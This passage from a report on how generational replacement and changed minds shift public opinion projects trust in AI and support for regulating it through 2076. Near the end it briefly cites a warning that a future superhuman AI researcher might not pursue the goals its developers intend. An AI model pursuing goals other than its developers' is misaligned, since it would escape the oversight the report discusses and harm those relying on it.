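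### Measuring how much change comes from replacement

The sociologist Glenn Firebaugh devised a simple way to divide a change in opinion between replacement and changed minds. It requires a survey that has asked the same question for many years. The researcher fits this equation to all the answers:

attitude = a + b × survey year + c × birth year

Here b is the yearly change among people born in the same year, and c is the difference between people in the same survey who were born a year apart. The within-cohort change is b times the number of years elapsed, and the contribution of replacement is c times the rise in the population's average birth year.

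In an imaginary country, support rises by 0.5 percentage points a year within each cohort (b) and is 0.25 points higher for each later birth year (c). Over 20 years, the average age of adults rises from 44 to 48, so their average birth year rises by 16 years instead of 20. Within-cohort change adds 0.5 × 20 = 10 points, and replacement adds 0.25 × 16 = 4 points. Replacement therefore accounts for 29% of the 14-point rise in support.

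The equation leaves out age because of the identification problem described earlier, so any effect of ageing ends up in b and c. In a second country, the generations don't differ and events change nobody's mind, but people lose 0.25 points of support with each year of age. The equation then gives b = −0.25 and c = 0.25. Over the same 20 years, within-cohort change is −5 points and replacement contributes +4. The total, a fall of one point, is correct, but the +4 comes from ageing and isn't evidence of a lasting difference between generations.

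The equation also assumes that attitudes change at the same rate in every cohort, but Americans' concern about AI has changed at different rates across cohorts since 2023. It also depends on surveys reaching each cohort in about the right proportions. Gummer (2019), in *Assessing Trends and Decomposing Change in Nonresponse Bias*, checked this for the main general social surveys in the US and Germany between 1980 and 2012 and found that the bias was fairly small and stable.

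### Changes that came mostly from living people

In 1954, the sociologist Samuel Stouffer surveyed 4,933 Americans about their tolerance of communists, atheists and socialists. Older people and less educated people were less tolerant, and Stouffer forecast that better-educated cohorts would make the country more tolerant. By 1972–73, tolerant answers had risen, as he forecast, by about 23 percentage points on average. Roughly nine of these points came from younger cohorts replacing older ones, including four from the younger cohorts' better education. But 13 points, more than half of the rise, came from growing tolerance in every cohort and at every level of education, which was the opposite of what Stouffer had expected.

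Attitudes toward same-sex marriage changed most dramatically. Burge (2019) uses the General Social Survey (GSS), which began in 1972, to show that support among Americans rose from 12.4% in 1988 to 29.6% in 2004, 56.5% in 2014 and two-thirds in 2018.

Replacement alone can't explain the 37-point rise in support for same-sex marriage between 2004 and 2018. Roughly a quarter of the adults in 2018 had come of age since 2004. If everyone older had kept their 2004 opinion and every newcomer had supported same-sex marriage, support in 2018 would have been about 47%. The older people who died in between were less supportive than average, but even if 35% of the survivors had been supporters in 2004, the total would have been only 51%. So at least 15 points of the rise came from people who changed their minds, and probably far more, since not all young adults were in favour.

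Changes in opinion as large as the shift on same-sex marriage are rare. Political scientists Page and Shapiro found that average opinion on most questions was stable between 1935 and 1990. Rosenfeld's *Moving a Mountain* extended their work with two long-running American surveys to judge how unusual the same-sex marriage shift was.

Pew Research Center's *Growing Support for Gay Marriage* (2013) describes how younger generations, already more accepting of homosexuality in 2003, became still more accepting over the next ten years, while older generations changed little. The gap between generations grew because younger people changed their minds. Someone who saw only the 2013 figures could easily have thought that each generation had held its views since youth.

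Dividing a trend this way doesn't explain why people changed. Lee and Mutz (2018) noted that researchers knew a great deal about who supported same-sex marriage but had little evidence about what had changed people's views.

### Changes in which replacement mattered more

Firebaugh and Davis (1988) found that generational replacement and individuals changing their minds both reduced prejudice against Black people among white Americans between 1972 and 1984. The balance between these two processes can shift over time. In *Prejudice, Bigotry, and Support for Compensatory Interventions to Address Black–White Inequalities*, Morgan (2022) describes white Americans' racial attitudes as fairly stable from 2006 to 2012. By 2020, their support for measures to reduce racial inequality had risen by much more than replacement could explain. Morgan suggests the revival of the movement for racial justice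 as a likely cause.

Generational replacement tends to shift attitudes more steadily than individual changes of mind, which come in bursts. Both processes made American attitudes to gender roles less traditional between 1972 and 1988. The contribution from replacement was steady, while that from individual change varied erratically from one survey to the next.

The decline in trust in other people fits Ryder's theory more closely. About 46% of Americans said in 1972 that most people can be trusted, compared with about a third in 2018. *Is Trust in Others Declining in America?* (Robinson and Jackson, 2001) linked much of the earlier decline to the lower trust of cohorts born since the 1940s.

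Religion in Britain has also declined largely through generational replacement. Voas and Crockett (2005), in *Religion in Britain*, found that each cohort was less religious than the one before and changed little as it aged. Two religious parents had only about an even chance of passing on their beliefs, so they estimated that institutional religion had a half-life of one generation.

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart made a successful forecast of this kind in 1971. He predicted that people who had grown up in the security of the postwar years would care less about order and stable prices ("materialist" goals) and more about free speech and having a say in decisions ("postmaterialist" goals). In 1970, materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by about four to one in six West European countries. Three decades later, the two groups were close to equal in size. Younger cohorts remained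 more postmaterialist than older ones throughout, although every cohort became more materialist when inflation rose. Some of those swings may be due to the standard survey question, which lists fighting rising prices as one of its four goals.

Population change rarely explains all of a change in attitudes. Davis's *Testing the Demographic Theory of Attitude Change* compared trends in 47 American attitudes between 1972 and 1996 with changes in the population's characteristics. The most relevant characteristic could explain about a third of the change in a typical attitude.

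### Whether adults change their minds for good

Most of these studies questioned different people each time, so they can't show whether an individual's change of mind lasts. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) studied this with GSS panels of adults interviewed three times over four years.

They compared two models of attitude change. In the *settled dispositions* model, each person has a fixed baseline, and an unusual answer is a temporary departure from it. In the *active updating* model, when a person changes their mind, the new view becomes their baseline.

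The models make different predictions about someone who opposes a policy in the first interview and supports it in the second. If her disposition is settled, her two answers are equally good guides to the third. If she has updated her view, the second answer is the better guide. Kiley and Vaisey therefore estimated this equation:

third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

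β shows how well the earlier answers predict the third, and φ is the weight of the second answer compared with the first. A φ of 0.5 means that both count equally, as the settled model predicts. As more people update their views, φ rises towards 1.

One question was whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all these changes had been temporary, about half of those people, or 129, would have repeated their new answer in the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey count the difference of 18 people as evidence of lasting change. The true number could be about 37, because if 37 people had changed for good and half of the other 220 had repeated their new answer by chance, the total would also be 147. Either number is less than 2% of the sample.

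Of the 183 questions tested, 75 showed no sign of updating. On most questions, less than 1% of the sample seemed to change their answer for good, and the share was never more than 5%. Age made a consistent difference on 22 questions, and people aged 30 or under updated more on most of them. On whether people can be trusted, only those aged 30 or under showed any evidence of updating, which supports the view that social trust changes through generational replacement.

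People updated their views on all six questions about gay rights. Party leaders were changing their own positions at the time, and the issue was constantly in the news. Support for legalising marijuana also rose in those years, but mostly through generational replacement.

Changes also lasted when people's circumstances helped maintain them. Someone who starts going to church makes friends there, and someone who buys a gun still has it two years later. The strongest sign of updating was in confidence in the leaders of the executive branch. This was mainly because a new president took office between two of the interviews, so the same question referred to different people.

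If everyone's opinion moves by the same amount in the same direction, the equation absorbs the shift into α, and φ doesn't reflect it. This weakness in the test matters for new issues. Random errors in people's answers also make lasting change harder to detect.

#### Later studies

Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, analysed the same questions with a method that makes fuller use of all three answers. They treated each question in each panel as a separate case. Settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of the 536 cases and updating in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. They caution that an opinion settled for four years can still change durably if circumstances change. Such circumstances seemed rare and mostly limited to major public events.

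Longer studies find lasting change more often, but it is usually small. Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, used panels of 3 to 36 years. According to Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, Lersch found lasting change on 297 of 428 questions, but people moved by an average of 0.07 standard deviations in ten years.

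Edelmann and colleagues compared changes in adults' views with stable differences between people, using 609 questions from five countries and setting aside random fluctuations. Changes during the study accounted for about 9% of the remaining variation for the median question, and the highest figure was 26%. Opinions on gender roles changed very little, while confidence in particular leaders and satisfaction with life changed more.

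The method counts everything that happened before a person's first interview as a stable difference. For someone who joins a panel at 60, that includes four decades of adult experience, so the other 91% may reflect adult experience as well as childhood.

### The alarm about young people and democracy

In *The Danger of Deconsolidation* (2016), the political scientists Roberto Foa and Yascha Mounk argued that citizens of established democracies, especially young ones, were turning away from democracy. Their best-known evidence came from the World Values Survey, which asked people to rate from 1 to 10 how essential it was to them to live in a democracy. Of Americans born before the Second World War, 72% chose 10, compared with about 30% of those born since 1980. A chart of the results by decade of birth spread widely, and its downward slope was easy to mistake for a decline over time.

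Erik Voeten, another political scientist, replied that the chart exaggerated the difference because it showed only the share who chose 10. Someone who answered 9 counted the same as someone who answered 1, and the average ratings of young and old were much closer. The survey had introduced the question only in the mid-2000s, and the chart compared people of different ages at about the same time, so it couldn't show that anyone's support had fallen.

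Some of Foa and Mounk's evidence was better because it compared Americans of about the same age in different years. Among those in their late teens or early twenties, the share who thought democracy was a bad way to run the country rose from 16% in 1995 to 24% in 2011. This rules out a simple age effect, but not a period effect. Voeten accepted that young Americans had become somewhat more open to alternatives to democracy but found little sign of a general decline in support across established democracies.

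In *Is Western Democracy Backsliding?* (2017), Pippa Norris objected that Foa and Mounk had relied on selected countries and questions. Across a wider range of Western democracies, the age gap was inconsistent, and where it existed it might be due to stage of life.

Amy Alexander and Christian Welzel similarly argued in *The Myth of Deconsolidation* (2017) that young people in earlier surveys had also been less enthusiastic about democracy than their elders, but had not gone on to reject it. They added that people of different ages might mean different things by "democracy". Younger people held more liberal values and were more likely to associate it with individual freedoms, while some older people who rated it highly had a more authoritarian idea of it.

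Foa and Mounk defended their conclusions, and the change among young Americans may have been real. But their most famous figures could not support a claim about generational decline.

A similar alarm arose in the 1980s, when many people believed that young white Americans were becoming more racist. *Young white adults* tested this belief with 12 questions about racial policy from two national surveys. Assuming ageing itself had a negligible effect, it found no sign that cohorts coming of age in the 1980s were less tolerant than earlier ones.

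### Young people and online privacy

Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, said in January 2010 that people had become comfortable sharing more information with more people, and that the social norm had evolved. Students had been among the first to share their personal lives online, so privacy seemed likely to matter less as their generation replaced older ones.

In a 2009 national survey, Americans aged 18 to 24 agreed with older adults on many questions about privacy, but they were more likely to believe mistakenly that the law already protected them (Hoofnagle et al., 2010, *How Different are Young Adults from Older Adults When it Comes to Information Privacy Attitudes and Policies?*).

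In *Silent Listeners* (2013), Stutzman, Gross and Acquisti followed the profiles of 5,076 early Facebook users in the Carnegie Mellon University network from 2005 to 2011. In the first years, these users showed less and less personal information to strangers in their network. Then Facebook changed its settings and interface, which stopped and partly reversed the trend. Meanwhile, the users shared more with their Facebook friends, and therefore with Facebook itself.

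The users came from one university, and the study can't show whether they became more guarded from getting older or from a general rise in awareness of the risks. But their openness in 2005 did not predict their later behaviour well. They became more careful about strangers while giving the company more information, and a change in the company's design affected what strangers could see more than years of growing caution did.

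### Which kind of attitude opinion on AI resembles

Opinion on AI currently looks more like opinion on same-sex marriage in the 2000s than like social trust. AI is constantly in the news, and politicians and companies are still changing their positions on it. Edelmann and colleagues suggest that people may update their views more on new issues, such as vaccines during the Covid-19 pandemic. The jump in American concern about AI just after ChatGPT's release is consistent with this.

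AI also resembles the presidency in Kiley and Vaisey's study, because the thing people are judging keeps changing. A student who said in 2023 that she trusted chatbots was describing systems that made frequent, obvious mistakes. If a pollster asks her again in 2050, the word "chatbots" will refer to very different systems, and her answer could change even if she is as trusting as before.

Reliance on AI may last longer than opinions about it. Kiley and Vaisey found that changes in social behaviour were more likely to persist than changes in private attitudes. An adult who starts using a chatbot at work may organise her job around it and find the habit hard to stop, as a regular churchgoer might. But adults of any age can form this habit, and Americans in their thirties and forties have nearly caught up with younger adults in using chatbots. Reliance could therefore become widespread and lasting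 without much generational replacement.

Opinions about AI could still settle later, because fewer people have a reason to reconsider once a technology is familiar and the arguments about it are old. Replacement might then cause most of the remaining change. Children may also be forming attitudes to AI that they will keep. Many of the opinions Kiley and Vaisey studied seemed settled by 18, the youngest age in the GSS, so surveys of adults would miss the years when those opinions settled.

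Replacement might also affect trust in AI indirectly, through older and more stable attitudes such as confidence in institutions, which was closely linked to trust in AI in the Melbourne study. American cohorts born since the 1940s are less trusting than their elders. If their lasting distrust of other people and institutions makes them wary of the companies that build AI, the country could become more sceptical of AI as they replace older cohorts. But people who distrust doctors and officials might instead prefer to ask a machine.

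## What generational replacement would do to opinion on AI

Generational replacement on its own would change opinion on AI slowly. If today's young adults kept their views for life and every later generation shared them, the share of adults worldwide who are willing to trust AI would rise by about five percentage points in fifty years. Support for regulating AI would fall by about eight points but remain well above half. These figures are this report's own calculations.

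### A projection from today's opinions

The opinions are those that Gillespie and colleagues found in the Melbourne study at ages 18–34, 35–54 and 55 and over. The population figures come from Visic, in *Population Pyramids for the World and 195 Countries*, who tabulates projections for July 2026 from the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024). If two-fifths of people aged 15–19 are adults, the three age groups make up 35.5%, 35.8% and 28.7% of the world's adults. The averages today are then:

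- Trust: 0.355 × 51 + 0.358 × 48 + 0.287 × 38 = 46%
- Regulation: 0.355 × 61 + 0.358 × 70 + 0.287 × 79 = 69%

Both are within a point of the study's own averages.

The projection assumes that no current adult changes their mind, that everyone who comes of age later has the same opinions as today's youngest group, and that the mix of ages stays as it is in 2026. In Firebaugh's terms, the first assumption sets within-cohort change to zero.

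In 2036, today's youngest group will be 28–44 years old, so everyone under 45 will have that group's opinions. People aged 45–64 will have the opinions of today's middle group, and people aged 65 and over will have those of today's oldest group. Weighting the three age bands by their shares of the adult population (55.2%, 29.9% and 14.9%) gives 48% for trust and 66% for regulation. The table repeats this step for later decades. The decimals only show the pace of change, since the survey is not that precise.

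| Year | Adults from today's youngest group or born later | Willing to trust AI | Think regulation is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 36% | 46.2% | 69.4% |
| 2036 | 55% | 48.2% | 66.4% |
| 2046 | 71% | 49.6% | 64.1% |
| 2056 | 85% | 50.4% | 62.5% |
| 2066 | 94% | 50.8% | 61.5% |
| 2076 | 99% | 51.0% | 61.1% |

Over the fifty years, trust rises by an average of one point a decade and support for regulation falls by a little under two. Change is faster in the first decade, when trust rises two points and support for regulation falls three, because the oldest people, who are replaced first, differ most from the young.

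Real replacement will probably be slower, because the world is ageing. *How many children under 5 worldwide?* gives UN projections of 2,409 million people under 18 in 2025 and 2,357 million in 2050. The number who turn 18 each year will therefore stay at roughly 130 million while the number of old people grows. If people aged 65 and over made up 18% of adults in 2036 instead of 15%, trust would be 47.8% instead of 48.2%.

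### If later generations trust AI even more

Children who grow up with chatbots might differ from older adults even more than today's young adults do. If everyone who turns 18 after 2026 differed from today's youngest group as much as that group differs from the oldest, 64% of these new adults would trust AI and only 43% would want it regulated.

They would make up 21% of adults in 2036, 42% in 2046 and 60% in 2056. By 2056, average trust would be 58% and support for regulation 52%. Support for regulation would fall below 50% in about 2060.

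This assumption is demanding, because opinion would have to jump by 13 points on trust and 18 on regulation between people now in their twenties and people now at school. None of the surveys of teenagers described earlier shows such a jump, although none asked the Melbourne study's questions.

Support for regulation would drop below half by 2046 only if no more than about 27% of the newcomers wanted it. Replacement could not remove the majority by 2036, because 53% of adults would still want regulation even if nobody who came of age in the next ten years did.

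### If young people grow out of their trust

If the gap is an age effect, only a change in the mix of ages could change average opinion, not the replacement of one generation by another. If the share of adults aged 55 and over grew from 29% to 38%, with 33% aged 35–54 and 29% under 35, trust would fall to 45% and support for regulation would rise to 71%, the opposite of what the forecast predicts.

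The U.S. population is already aging. The share of people aged 65 and over rose from 12.4% in 2004 to 18.0% in 2024, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Older Adults Outnumber Children in 11 States* (2025). The bureau expects it to reach 23.4% by 2060, according to MA Healthy Aging Collaborative's *US Census Bureau Releases ‘An Aging World 2025’ Report* (2026).

Both accounts may be partly right. If half of each gap lasts for life and half fades with age, the long-run changes are half as large as they would be if the gaps lasted in full, or about two and a half points for trust and four for regulation. These figures exclude any effect of an ageing population.

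### American opinion gives a different answer

In the Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey, 55% of Americans under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 52% of all adults. If they kept that view and later generations shared it, the overall share would rise by three points over the next half-century. The share of Americans who expect AI to harm society would also rise, from about 40% to 48%.

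The same calculation with Pew's August 2024 figures would have given the opposite result. Then, 39% of under-30s were more concerned than excited, compared with 51% of all adults, so concern seemed likely to fall by 12 points. The projection changed direction in less than two years because young people's opinions changed.

The Melbourne figures could become outdated just as quickly. Willingness to rely on AI fell nine points between 2022 and 2024, almost twice the rise in trust that replacement would bring in fifty years. It fell from 43% to 21% in Japan and from 67% to 53% in Brazil. A projection that holds everyone's opinion fixed can therefore show how much replacement would contribute, but it predicts poorly what people will think.

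### Where the next adults will come from

Average trust in AI worldwide could also rise because countries where more people trust it have more children. Nigeria has about twice as many people as Japan but seven times as many children under 15. In the Melbourne study, 79% of Nigerian respondents and 28% of Japanese respondents were willing to trust AI.

Suppose the world contained only these two countries, and children in each grew up to be as trusting as the adults there now. Average trust would be 57% among people who are 15 and over today, but 73% among the children once they had grown up. Trust would rise steeply even though no generation in either country differed from its parents.

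Nigeria and Japan are an extreme pair, and Gillespie and colleagues' Nigerian respondents were more urban than the country as a whole. Still, the effect could be larger than the age gap's. It would matter less for regulation, because most laws are national and population growth in Nigeria doesn't change how people vote in Japan.

### Workers, managers and voters

The people who oversee AI at work are replaced sooner than the population as a whole, because they leave their jobs at retirement rather than at death. The next table assumes that workers are everyone aged 18–64, that managers are everyone aged 35–64, and that both groups have the same opinions as other people their age. For voters, it uses the turnout rates from the earlier example: 50% under 35, 65% at 35–54 and 75% at 55 and over.

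| Think regulation is needed | 2026 | 2036 | 2046 | 2056 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 69.4% | 66.4% | 64.1% | 62.5% |
| Voters | 70.5% | 67.2% | 64.7% | 62.8% |
| Workers | 67.7% | 64.2% | 62.5% | 61.0% |
| Managers | 72.5% | 66.4% | 63.5% | 61.0% |

Opinion changes fastest among managers. In the first decade, their support for regulation falls by six points, twice as much as among all adults, and their trust in AI rises from 45% to 49%. Everyone now over 55 will have retired by 2036, and people now aged 25–34 will have moved into management.

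Generational replacement may affect how people check AI inside companies if managers think like other people their age. That is doubtful, because managers in the Charter survey were more willing than other staff to trust AI over their own judgement. If the job makes people more trusting of AI, or companies promote people who already trust it, the next generation of managers might differ little from the present one.

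Voters stay only slightly more favourable to regulation than the whole population.

### Forecasts of AI progress

AI could change far faster than the population. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI that a company would rather use without any human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Their main evidence is an estimate by the evaluation group METR that AI is already speeding up progress at the company Anthropic. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

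By the end of 2027, generational replacement would have raised trust by about 0.2 points and lowered support for regulation by about 0.3 points. Both changes are too small for an ordinary opinion poll to detect.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. His median date for full automation is 2040, and he sees about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). By 2040, generational replacement would have raised trust to 49% and lowered support for regulation to 65%. About seven in ten adults in 2040 are already adults now. People who have had chatbots since infancy will only be starting to come of age, so they will have had almost no chance to vote, manage anyone or write a law.

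Even this slower forecast has moved to an earlier date. In an earlier interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel asked Erdil why fully automating remote work should take another 30 years, which would have put it in the 2050s. By then, most of the generational replacement in the projection will have happened.

Powerful AI may exist long before it has changed how most people live. *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk published on the site Normal Tech, argues that society takes decades to adapt to AI and has not really begun to, even in software engineering. If adaptation takes thirty years, the projection shows today's under-35s and later generations making up 85% of adults by the end of that period. Their influence would be greatest in this case, but opinion would still shift by only about four points on trust and seven on regulation.

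The early years may also matter more than the later ones. If governments and companies decide in the next decade who can switch AI systems off, who must check their work and who is liable for their mistakes, most of the people making those decisions will be people who are already over 35. Later generations could change the rules, but they would first have to overcome any dependence on AI that had built up.

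### The same question about different systems

AI systems may have improved enough by 2050 to justify greater reliance on them. Suppose someone answers 80 out of 100 medical questions correctly by herself. If a chatbot gets 70 right, she would do worse by copying all its answers. If a later chatbot gets 95 right, copying all its answers would leave her with the chatbot's five mistakes instead of her own 20.

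A rise in trust from 46% to 51% could therefore be smaller than the improvement in AI's reliability justifies. It would suggest that people had become more credulous only if reliability had not improved as much as trust.

A system could answer medical questions almost perfectly and still be dangerous to put in charge of a hospital. Lifland and colleagues warn that companies are not on track to ensure that a superhuman AI researcher pursues the goals its developers intend. Many people already distinguish between using AI and giving it control. When Gillespie and colleagues asked employees how humans and AI should share decisions such as hiring and promotion, 45% chose a split of 75% human and 25% AI, while only 12% wanted AI to make most or all of the decision.

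People may come to interpret the question about regulation differently too. In the Melbourne study, younger people were also more likely to think existing AI laws were sufficient. If governments pass effective laws, more people may say AI needs no regulation because they take the existing rules for granted. Lower support for regulation in 2050 could then reflect satisfaction with human oversight rather than indifference to it.

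Pollsters could ask people how often an AI system would have to be right before they followed its medical advice without checking. The answers would depend less on the state of the technology. If 20-year-olds in 2050 named a lower figure than 20-year-olds do now, they would be more willing to defer to a system of the same quality. If they named the same figure but relied on AI more, the more likely reason would be that the systems had improved.
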